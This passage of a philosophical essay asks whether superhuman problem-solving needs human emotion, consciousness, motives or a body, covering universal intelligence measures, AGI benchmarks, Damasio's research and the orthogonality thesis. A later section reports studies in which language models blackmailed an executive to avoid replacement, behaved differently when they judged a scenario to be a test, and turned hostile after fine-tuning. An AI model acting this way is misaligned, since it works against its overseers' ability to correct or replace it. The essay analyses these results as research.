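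AIXI's rule involves planning, but the measure Υ places no limits on how an agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. A table of good actions would likewise score well on Υ, and Legg and Hutter accept this because they require only that the agent can solve a huge range of problems. That seems the right standard for a singularity, although a table would not help start one, because it could contain only designs for better machines that somebody had already worked out.

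### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Chess takes many bits to describe on most computers, but a computer with a built-in command for chess would need only a few. K therefore has no definite value until somebody chooses a universal computer, called the reference machine. To see how much can depend on this choice, suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

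| Environment | Complexity (weight) on one machine | Complexity (weight) on another | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 (1/4) | 5 (1/32) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 (1/8) | 3 (1/8) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 (1/32) | 2 (1/4) | 0 | 0.6 |

On the original machine, A scores (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 0.2) + (1/32 × 0) = 0.275. B scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244, so A counts as more intelligent. The other machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments. A now scores 1/32 + 0.025, or about 0.056, while B still scores 0.244 because it does equally well in every environment. B's score is now more than four times A's, although neither agent has changed.

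A well-known theorem limits such shifts. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing the machine changes complexities by no more than the length of that program. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but they matter a great deal for Υ, because every bit changes a weight by a factor of two and the simplest environments carry most of the weight. In the example, a shift of three bits reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew about the problem in 2007 and expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

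Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any version of AIXI there is a reference machine on which it scores almost nothing, although some other agent scores almost the maximum. In the proof they take whatever action AIXI would choose first and construct an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other action leads to full reward for ever. They give this environment nearly all the weight and share the rest among the others, so every computable environment still has some weight and the result is a legitimate version of Υ. They also proved that any computable policy can get arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable machine, so even an agent that does nothing can be nearly the most intelligent by this measure.

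Experience may not correct a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will end all rewards permanently. As long as the policy yields tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the rewards would have continued. Extra exploration would correct this in the long run, but the agent would have to try actions it knew were likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

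Nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would justify banning contrived machines, although Leike and Hutter do call theirs unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal computers by how easily they imitate one another, and showed that the ranking he wanted does not exist. If the rule were instead that the machine must be easy to translate to and from some standard computer, the choice of standard would still need to be justified. Such a rule might also exclude little. If the threat in Leike and Hutter's example holds whenever the policy yields more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, their contrived machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

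Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This weakens Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that Υ is objective more than it weakens premise 2, because an engineer can choose a reference machine without knowing anything about minds. Justifying the choice is harder, because different machines give different weights to problems. Somebody who chose a machine because it ranked people above chess computers would be relying on human judgement again. For a singularity, however, we already know that one important problem is designing better machines in the physical world. That problem depends on physics and engineering and has little to do with psychology.

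### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

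If two programs play a new game equally well, but one learned it from ten games and the other from ten million, the first rates higher on Chollet's definition. It might also score higher on Υ, since a slow learner misses early rewards, but Υ is not reduced for knowledge that the builders put in beforehand. On Chollet's definition, a table of ready-made answers would show the intelligence of whoever filled it in.

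To compare a machine's efficiency with a person's, a tester has to allow for what each knew at the start, and people are born with some knowledge. Chollet therefore built his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on a short list of concepts that developmental psychologists believe infants grasp very early. These include basic number and geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid.

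Chollet's list of starting knowledge plays much the same role as the reference machine in Υ, because it determines which problems count as simple. Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice of machine would hardly matter. Chollet openly chooses human starting knowledge, which gives the test a definite meaning but makes a claim about human minds part of the specification. The abstract definition does not depend on that claim. A researcher could measure how efficiently a machine learns from a different starting point, such as what a bat needs to know to navigate by echoes, but the result would be hard to compare with a person's.

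### Tests based on human abilities

Researchers could estimate Υ by generating random programs to serve as environments and weighting an agent's results by each program's length. Hutter reported in 2012 that approximations of the measure had ranked systems of limited intelligence consistently. But a score on random programs doesn't show whether a system can do a person's job, and the recent frameworks for measuring progress towards AGI use human categories again.

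*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving many tests to many people and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. Its framework covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the score, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory, visual and auditory processing, and speed. A perfect score represents an adult who has mastered all ten. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its newer GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Stronger models have since replaced both.

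The scores show a difficulty in applying these categories to machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to this definition. The correlation behind *g* need not hold among machines. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be bizarre in a healthy adult. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, since a system that scores 90 per cent overall could still have a kind of amnesia.

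*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, rates this one highly for its long history of test construction and its precise reference group. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough for a system to qualify.

Legg is one of the researchers behind *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026. It too lists ten faculties, but draws them from psychology and neuroscience broadly rather than from a single theory. Eight are basic, such as attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the rest. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate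 the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

The DeepMind researchers cite Marr and say they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. They think some parts of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have processes that people lack. Their scale also has the weakness that made Legg reject IQ in 2007. Once a system beats everybody in the sample, a percentage cannot show whether it is slightly better than the best person or a thousand times better. This matters little when testing progress towards human abilities, but it means the scale cannot measure progress during a singularity, which begins at the scale's upper limit.

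### The dispute over whether people are general

Both frameworks treat human intelligence as the model of generality. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, denied on a podcast that human intelligence is general at all. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and that their sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

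Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers of Turing's theory, so with enough time, memory and data a brain could learn anything computable. In response to LeCun's point that people play chess poorly, Hassabis said it was amazing that they had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

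LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues answered in a 2026 paper that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good only in comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer can now beat him easily. Defining generality by what people can do and then calling people general is circular. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that even if brains were approximately Turing machines, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

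Hassabis and LeCun are using very different standards. Hassabis's is easy to meet, because a program that tries every possible solution in turn will solve a great many problems if it has unlimited time, and Legg and Hutter had remarked in 2007 that this needs little intelligence. LeCun's is impossible to meet. A typical rule for turning the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no has no description much shorter than a table with 2^100 entries, about 10^30, so no brain or computer could store it. The useful standard between these extremes is how many kinds of problem a system can learn to solve in a realistic time. People do well by that standard compared with other animals or with Deep Blue, but how they compare with all possible machines is unknown. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very highly on Υ, because much of the brain is set up to process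 information from human senses.

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as a goal. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem averages over all problems equally, whereas Υ gives more weight to simple ones. The critics' stronger objection is that no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, but Υ can still rank agents even if none of them reaches the top of the scale.

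Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns. They object to Chollet's human benchmarks, arguing that systems can surpass people through self-play or large-scale search without imitating them. Yet their definition still uses human abilities as the minimum, and they do not specify what makes a task useful.

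Premise 2 does not depend on whether LeCun or Hassabis is right. If LeCun is right, human abilities are an odd subset of a much larger set, which is a reason to define the goal more abstractly. If Hassabis is right, generality is a property of Turing machines and can be defined without psychology. The range of intellectual tasks that people can do is also a meaningful target, whether or not it counts as "general".

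### Whether a human yardstick is a model of the mind

Measuring a machine against humans does not by itself make it a model of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, James Watt's term for rating steam engines against horses. A ten-horsepower engine is not a model of ten horses, and a system that outperforms 90 per cent of adults on a reasoning test may likewise reason quite differently from any of them.

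The comparison with horses is limited because engineers can convert horsepower into watts, a unit defined without reference to animals. Υ was an attempt to find a similar unit for intelligence, but Leike and Hutter's theorems show that its results depend on the choice of reference machine. Until somebody finds a better unit, people will probably keep using human abilities to decide which tests matter.

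A test can still come close to judging a system's method rather than its abilities. *A Definition of AGI* tests the narrow abilities that underlie human performance, because a system might pass broader tasks through "compensatory strategies", such as looking up documents instead of remembering what happened to it. If looking things up served every purpose that memory serves, marking the system down would mean insisting on the human method. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason, based on what the system can do. They argue that a searchable database is not yet a substitute for learning from private conversations and changing circumstances over a long time.

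The yardstick could also influence how systems are built. A company whose system scored zero for memory storage might study how the hippocampus stores memories and program the same procedure. The company would then be modelling human cognition, but by choice, since any method that worked would raise the score.

Some items on these tests also have little to do with a singularity. Auditory processing, which includes keeping a beat and judging music, makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. The same paper separately defines "recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human help and produce much more advanced systems. It also allows that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI. Recursive AI is close to the machine that Good described in 1965. Its definition mentions humans only to exclude their help, and a machine could meet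 it without being able to keep a beat.

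## Whether intelligence needs emotion, consciousness or human motives

Premise 3 of the argument for separability holds that superior problem-solving can exist without the rest of human mental life. Most objections start from a fact about people, for example that people who lose their emotions make poor decisions. Such a fact counts against premise 3 only if it holds for every intelligent system. By analogy, a runner has to sweat to lose heat on a hot day, but a car can lose heat through a radiator.

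In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it and a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks. One counterexample is enough to rule a property out. Bakshi needs this test because human intelligence is the only example available, and researchers could easily mistake its incidental features for requirements. Bakshi still keeps twenty-three candidate requirements and concludes that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI, so the test is not biased towards optimism about machines.

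### Damasio's somatic markers

The best-known scientific case that intelligence needs emotion is the somatic marker hypothesis, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Damasio had studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. One patient, whom he calls Elliot, had lost part of his frontal lobes during surgery for a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could suggest sensible solutions to social problems. Yet he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through a series of bad decisions, and he described these losses with little feeling.

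Damasio proposed that people learn to associate situations with the bodily feelings that followed them. When someone later considers a similar option, the brain revives part of the feeling, such as a tightening of the gut. This "somatic marker" rules out some options before deliberate reasoning begins and makes others more attractive. A person without such markers has to compare consequences one by one. Damasio once offered another patient two appointment dates, and the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each.

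The same patient had driven to the hospital on icy roads the day before. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but he calmly followed the correct procedure and arrived safely. So even in people, the lack of an emotional reaction can sometimes improve a decision.

### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game in 1994 to reproduce the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. The player starts with 2,000 dollars in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card pays a fixed sum, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, although the player doesn't know this in advance.

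| Deck | Gain on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B.

In 1997 the team repeated the game with ten healthy players and six patients, measuring their sweating and stopping at intervals to ask what they understood. The healthy players began to sweat when they were about to choose from a bad deck, before they could explain what was wrong with it. Seven of them eventually worked out how the decks differed, and the other three chose well anyway. Three of the patients also worked it out but still chose badly. None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Damasio's interpretation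 was that the feeling guided good choices before conscious knowledge did, and that knowledge without the feeling was not enough to choose well.

Later experiments weakened this reading. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually report which decks were better. The original questions had been too vague to detect this knowledge, so the results could be explained without an unconscious signal. Sabrina Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks but now sweated more before choosing them, which suggests that sweating reflects the size of the stakes rather than how bad the option is.

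In the standard game, decks A and B pay out several times before the first penalty, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) moved the penalties nearer the start, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. The patients' difficulty may therefore lie in reversing a preference they have learned.

People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the nerves controlling heartbeat and sweating, also played the game without impairment in a 2004 study by Hugo Critchley, Raymond Dolan and colleagues. Damasio can answer that the brain sometimes represents a bodily feeling without producing it, through what he calls an "as-if" loop. This answer preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to test. It also makes a somatic marker more like something a computer could have, an internal signal that an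 option is good or bad.

None of these criticisms accounts for Elliot's ruined life, and it remains plausible that emotion helps people choose. But all the evidence comes from human brains that evolved to use emotion and then lost some of the tissue involved, so it doesn't show that an intelligence built differently would need emotion.

### Whether a reward signal can do the same work

A very simple program can learn the Iowa gambling task. It keeps an estimate Q of each deck's value, starting at zero, and after each card it moves the estimate towards the result r:

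Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If α is 0.1 and the large penalties in decks B and D both fall on the ninth card, the program's estimates after eight cards from each deck are about 57 dollars for B and 28 dollars for D. It therefore ranks B above D, the same mistake a human beginner makes. The ninth card from B brings a net loss of 1,150 dollars, which lowers that deck's estimate to about −64 dollars. The ninth card from D brings a net loss of 200 dollars, which lowers its estimate to about 6 dollars. The program now ranks D above B, and the new estimates explain the change without any assumption that it dreads deck B.

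Damasio's somatic markers also narrow the options before reasoning starts, and programs can do this too. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position, so its search could skip most of the legal moves.

A defender of emotion might reply that such a signal is an emotion, since it does what an emotion does. This is consistent with Premise 3, which would then mean that a problem-solver needs some way of assigning value to outcomes but not human feelings. Builders can add a value signal without modelling human emotion, because the formal problem of choosing between rewards already requires one.

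But emotions do more than rank options. In 1967 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that any system with several goals and limited attention needs a way to interrupt what it is doing when something urgent happens. He thought that emotion served this purpose in people. His argument has the form that Bakshi's test requires, because it starts from the needs of any limited system. It shows that such a system needs an interrupt, which ordinary computers already have, though a machine in an unfamiliar world would also need to judge well what was urgent.

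Critics who invoke emotion against the singularity usually assert more than this. Jordi Vallverdú, in a commentary in *Singularity Hypotheses*, calls emotions a basic part of "any rational being" but gives no separate argument for the claim. The biologist Athena Andreadis, in an essay quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, writes that without empathy people are at best idiot savants and at worst psychotic killers. That is a serious warning about character, but a killer without empathy may still be good at solving problems. The Integral Options blog post *David Chalmers* (2010) presents Damasio's work as the best "proof" that machines will never have human emotions, yet grants in the same sentence that people can build highly intelligent machines, which is all that Premise 3 requires.

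### Chalmers on consciousness and behaviour

Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, have argued that a program could reproduce everything a person does and still lack a mind. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, disagrees, but he shows in *The Singularity* (2010) that the question makes no difference to the argument for an intelligence explosion. He measures intelligence only by a system's behaviour and dispositions to behave. Machines that produce superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they experience anything.

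Chalmers goes further and removes the word "intelligence" from the argument. An explosion needs some capacity G, such as programming ability, that meets two conditions. People must be able to build systems with more of G than they have, and any increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more of it. If another capacity H, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with G, H will explode too. Neither condition refers to experience. A singularity might also leave some mental capacities unchanged, because they might not rise with G. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would.

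The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that machines might process information without understanding it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that anyone who thinks intelligence consists in understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument. If people can build a system with human-level understanding, the rest of the argument is unchanged. This reply works if understanding affects what a system can do. If understanding means a private experience that makes no difference to behaviour, a machine could lack it and still design a better machine.

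### Seth's case for tying consciousness to life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's present course but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things.

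Part of the case is that a brain does not divide neatly into software and hardware. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives the example of neurons, which interact with the body's metabolism. A complete simulation of the brain would have to include that metabolism, and it is unclear what else it would need. Just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, even a complete simulation of a brain might not be conscious.

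In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into machines, and the boundary would not lie between life and computation.

Even if Seth is right about all of this, premise 3 is not undermined. In an interview with Nautilus, Seth calls consciousness and intelligence "very different things". A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth and his critics disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like addition. Problem-solving is like addition, since a correct proof is equally correct whether a person or a simulation produces it.

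Seth's view would threaten premise 3 only if consciousness does something in human thought that no unconscious process could do. According to global workspace theory, a popular theory in psychology, consciousness makes one piece of information available to many parts of the brain at once. But a computer can also broadcast information to its parts. If broadcasting is all there is to consciousness, a computer that does this will be conscious, and if consciousness also requires life, the computer will do the same job without being conscious. Consciousness might have some other function that only living matter can perform, but nobody has identified one. Chalmers allows that consciousness may help to cause behaviour but sees little reason to think its contribution would be impossible to emulate.

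### Stross and the replies of 2011

Motives raise a different difficulty, because a system that wanted nothing would have no reason to improve itself. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2011) doubts that anybody would build a machine with suitable motives. He describes human intelligence as a product of human physiology that survived because it helped primates to survive. Most of what helps a primate is of no use to a machine or to the people who paid for it, so builders would leave out the need for sleep, laziness, emotional instability and "motivations of its own". Stross would not want a self-driving car to argue about where to go, for example.

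Stross also described a way to avoid selfish machines, an idea he credited to the novelist Karl Schroeder. Some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an object outside their bodies. An engineer might similarly make a machine whose sense of self centred on its owner, so that it treated the owner's needs as its own and was no more likely to turn on its owner than people are to shoot themselves.

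Munkittrick (2011), in *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, summarised Stross as claiming that human intelligence involves embodiment, self-interest (Munkittrick's word) and an evolutionary origin, and that AI will not or should not copy it. Stross argues mainly by predicting what customers will want, and assumes that a machine could drive, keep house and understand hints without any motives of its own. Stross is therefore closer on premise 3 to the defenders of separability than to their critics.

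Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), attacked Stross's prediction. According to The New Atlantis, he said that his side did want AIs that try to make themselves more intelligent, and would build them whether Stross liked it or not. This is a good answer to a claim about what people will build, since a single determined group could prove such a claim wrong. In Munkittrick's summary, Anissimov and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also argued that general intelligence need not work like human intelligence or arise in the same way.

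The journalist Alex Knapp answered that nobody could claim to work around human thinking while so much of it remained unknown. In a passage that Futurismic reproduces, Knapp cited as evidence apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots, which solve problems by reasoning but have minds very different from ours. These examples support Anissimov and Goertzel's position better than they support Knapp's, because they show that problem-solving comes in several forms and that some of them evolved without human motives. It remains unproven that any of the other forms could become fully general.

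The economist Robin Hanson, himself sceptical of a sudden singularity, thought Stross had missed the important questions. In *Stross on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that hand-coded AIs would probably be helpful and free of many human failings, but points out that we can infer little from this about when they will arrive or how fast they will improve.

Stross's helpful machine might also acquire something like self-interest as a by-product. A machine sent to fetch its owner's medicine cannot do so if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goals give a capable agent reasons of this sort to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own abilities. If he is right, builders cannot prevent self-protection merely by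 leaving out a survival instinct.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count grains of sand, calculate digits of pi or make paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine with the goal of making paperclips would count as intelligent if it was very good at achieving that goal.

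AIXI, the ideal agent from Hutter's theory, maximises whatever reward its environment supplies, so changing the reward changes its goal but not its method. It has no concern even for its own survival. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model* that AIXI's definition assumes it will always go on choosing actions, so it cannot take its own destruction into account. This would be a serious defect in a real machine, but it shows that a definition of ideal problem-solving need not include self-interest.

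Chalmers presents the main philosophical objection as a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that reason serves whatever goals an agent has, while Kant thought that some goals are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also cause a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Bostrom answers that the thesis concerns intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at achieving goals, so a paperclip-making machine might be irrational by Kant's standards and still outwit everybody who tried to stop it.

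Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), object to using "intelligence" in the narrow sense of skill at pursuing a fixed goal. They argue that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis relies on this sense, while the case for a singularity relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth having. If so, anyone who argues for both conclusions is using "intelligence" in two senses. This is a fair objection to arguments that switch between them. But an agent that examines its goals has to judge them by some standard, and if that standard comes from its existing goals, it may examine them thoroughly and keep them. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection pushes every sufficiently intelligent agent in the same direction.

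Some combinations of intelligence and goal cannot exist, and Bostrom's "almost any" allows for these exceptions. An insect-like machine could not aim to reform the tax system, because it could not represent a tax system. An agent whose only aim was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

A practical objection is that the thesis describes what is possible, not which goals a particular way of building machines will produce. A training method might reliably produce one kind of goal even though others are possible in principle.

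Premise 3 requires only that one generally intelligent system could lack human motives. This is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which covers nearly every combination of goal and ability. Kant's view is also compatible with premise 3, because he thought morality bound all rational beings, not only humans. If a superintelligent machine discovered morality by reasoning, its builders would not have needed to model human psychology to make it moral.

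A singularity requires a motive of some sort. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle to a singularity, because people may decide not to build greater intelligence and intelligent machines may decide not to build successors. But a human instruction to build a better machine would be enough if the machine reliably follows it, so the motive need not resemble ambition or curiosity.

### Motives that language models learn from text

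Language models complicate the question of whether intelligence needs human motives, because they learn from text by and about people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Some models did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goals, so protecting the company's goals could not fully explain the behaviour.

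This resembles a human fear of death, but it could have other causes. By Omohundro's reasoning, any capable agent will protect itself, whatever it learned from. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The difference counts against the idea that the model was simply continuing a story, although a model's statements about what it believes are uncertain evidence.

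Changing the training data in an experiment can separate these explanations better. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion adjustable weights on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding documents in which AIs behaved badly made the models choose bad actions more often, while adding documents in which they behaved well reduced the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The models were small by current standards, and choosing an action in a written scenario is not the same as having a lasting motive. Still, the models' inclinations changed with the text while the learning method stayed the same, which is strong evidence that models take at least some of their inclinations from their data.

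Training a model to show one human-like trait may also bring out others. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explained that it was for a class on security. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly write bad code. It may have absorbed an association from human writing, in which a person who deceives customers is also likely to be unpleasant in other ways.

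These results show that one way of building capable systems tends to produce human-like motives along with the abilities, but they don't show that intelligence requires human motives. If the tendency holds for stronger models, Bostrom's thesis could be true of possible machines and still be a poor guide to the ones companies train.

### What separability means for safety

If intelligence can exist without human motives, people will make mistakes when they predict a machine's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place. Yampolskiy and Fox call this anthropomorphic bias. They argue that the close link between human abilities and human goals is an accident of evolution, which gave people desires for survival, status and fairness because those desires helped their ancestors to reproduce. Markets and evolution are powerful processes for finding solutions, yet neither has feelings or plans.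 Many people use contraception, which shows that they do not share evolution's "goal" of reproduction.

Cooperation is the most important example. People have reason to keep their promises because others can reward or punish them. Human help or punishment would matter little to a machine far more powerful than humanity, so it would need some other reason to treat people well. Hanson suggested handling conflicts with intelligent machines through contracts and law, as older and younger generations do. Chalmers replied that if the machines' motives differ from ours, we can infer little about how they would respond to contracts from how people do.

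The bias can also make people too pessimistic. A machine need not want power or resent its owners. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that an AGI could have "a quite inhuman altruism", because its designers could give it goals that concern only other people. They limit their claim, however, because machines near the human level may need some human shortcuts in reasoning, and builders may model the first of them partly on people. Language models provide a further reason for this limit, since they learned from human writing, and a model of the human mind therefore has some value in predicting their behaviour.

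In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part includes the cortex and, Byrnes estimates, makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume. It starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world during life. The steering part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for other people's approval. It works somewhat like the reward function in reinforcement learning.

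Byrnes worries that engineers may discover how the learning part works before they understand the social drives. They could then build a machine that learns like a human but has a crude reward, such as profit, and no compassion. Byrnes wants researchers to find out how the steering part produces sympathy and guilt, so that engineers can build something similar into a machine. This is difficult because the concepts involved are learned. No gene can specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will represent a friend in pain, yet people reliably develop feelings about friends in pain. Byrnes looks for inborn circuits that react to simple cues, such as faces and cries, and that then train the responses of the rest of the brain.

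Yampolskiy and Fox's warning against assuming that a machine will have human motives is compatible with Byrnes's programme, which aims to build some in deliberately. Both start from the belief that a capable machine will not necessarily be kind. Byrnes's theory also implies a similar separation between ability and motives within the brain, because the same learning system could serve very different drives.

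Byrnes's approach would require a model of human cognition in the sense that the separability claim excludes, because builders would be copying a procedure that the brain uses. Engineers might therefore be able to build a general intelligence without such a model but need one to build a machine that people can trust. Other approaches to making a system trustworthy do not require copying the brain, such as training on human judgements of the system's behaviour or restricting what it can do. Brain emulation, by contrast, copies the brain itself. Chalmers notes that emulated people would probably begin with human values, which is a reason to prefer them for safety even if other machines are easier to build, although power might change them as it has changed people.

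## Whether intelligence needs a body

Damasio's somatic markers are bodily feelings, but some critics think intelligence depends on the body for reasons unrelated to emotion.

1. Concepts get their meaning from sensing things and acting on them.
2. A system without a body cannot sense or act, so its concepts have no meaning.
3. General intelligence requires meaningful concepts.

Therefore, a system without a body cannot be generally intelligent.

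The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the first step in 1990 with the example of a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The person can look up any word but will find only more Chinese words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts Harnad's conclusion that symbols have to connect to sensory experience at some point. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the idea to language models in 2020, arguing that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

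Even if the argument is sound, an engineer can give a program a body, such as a wheeled robot, without modelling how people think. The argument would weaken the separability claim only if the machine needed a body much like a person's, or had to use its body much as a person does.

### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that intelligence needs a body. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million stored facts to give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought the harder problem was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. Minsky suggested "frames", which listed the relevant facts about typical situations such as birthday parties. But the program would need another frame to recognise a birthday party, and another to choose that frame, and so on without end.

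Dreyfus believed that people see what is relevant without searching a list. Somebody betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results. But if the horse turns out to be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, the bettor sees at once that this could matter. A teacher in a warm classroom notices the windows and ignores the chalk dust, because experience has changed how the room looks. What stands out also depends on a person's needs, size and ways of moving. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need "a model of a body very much like ours", and that nobody had any chance of building one.

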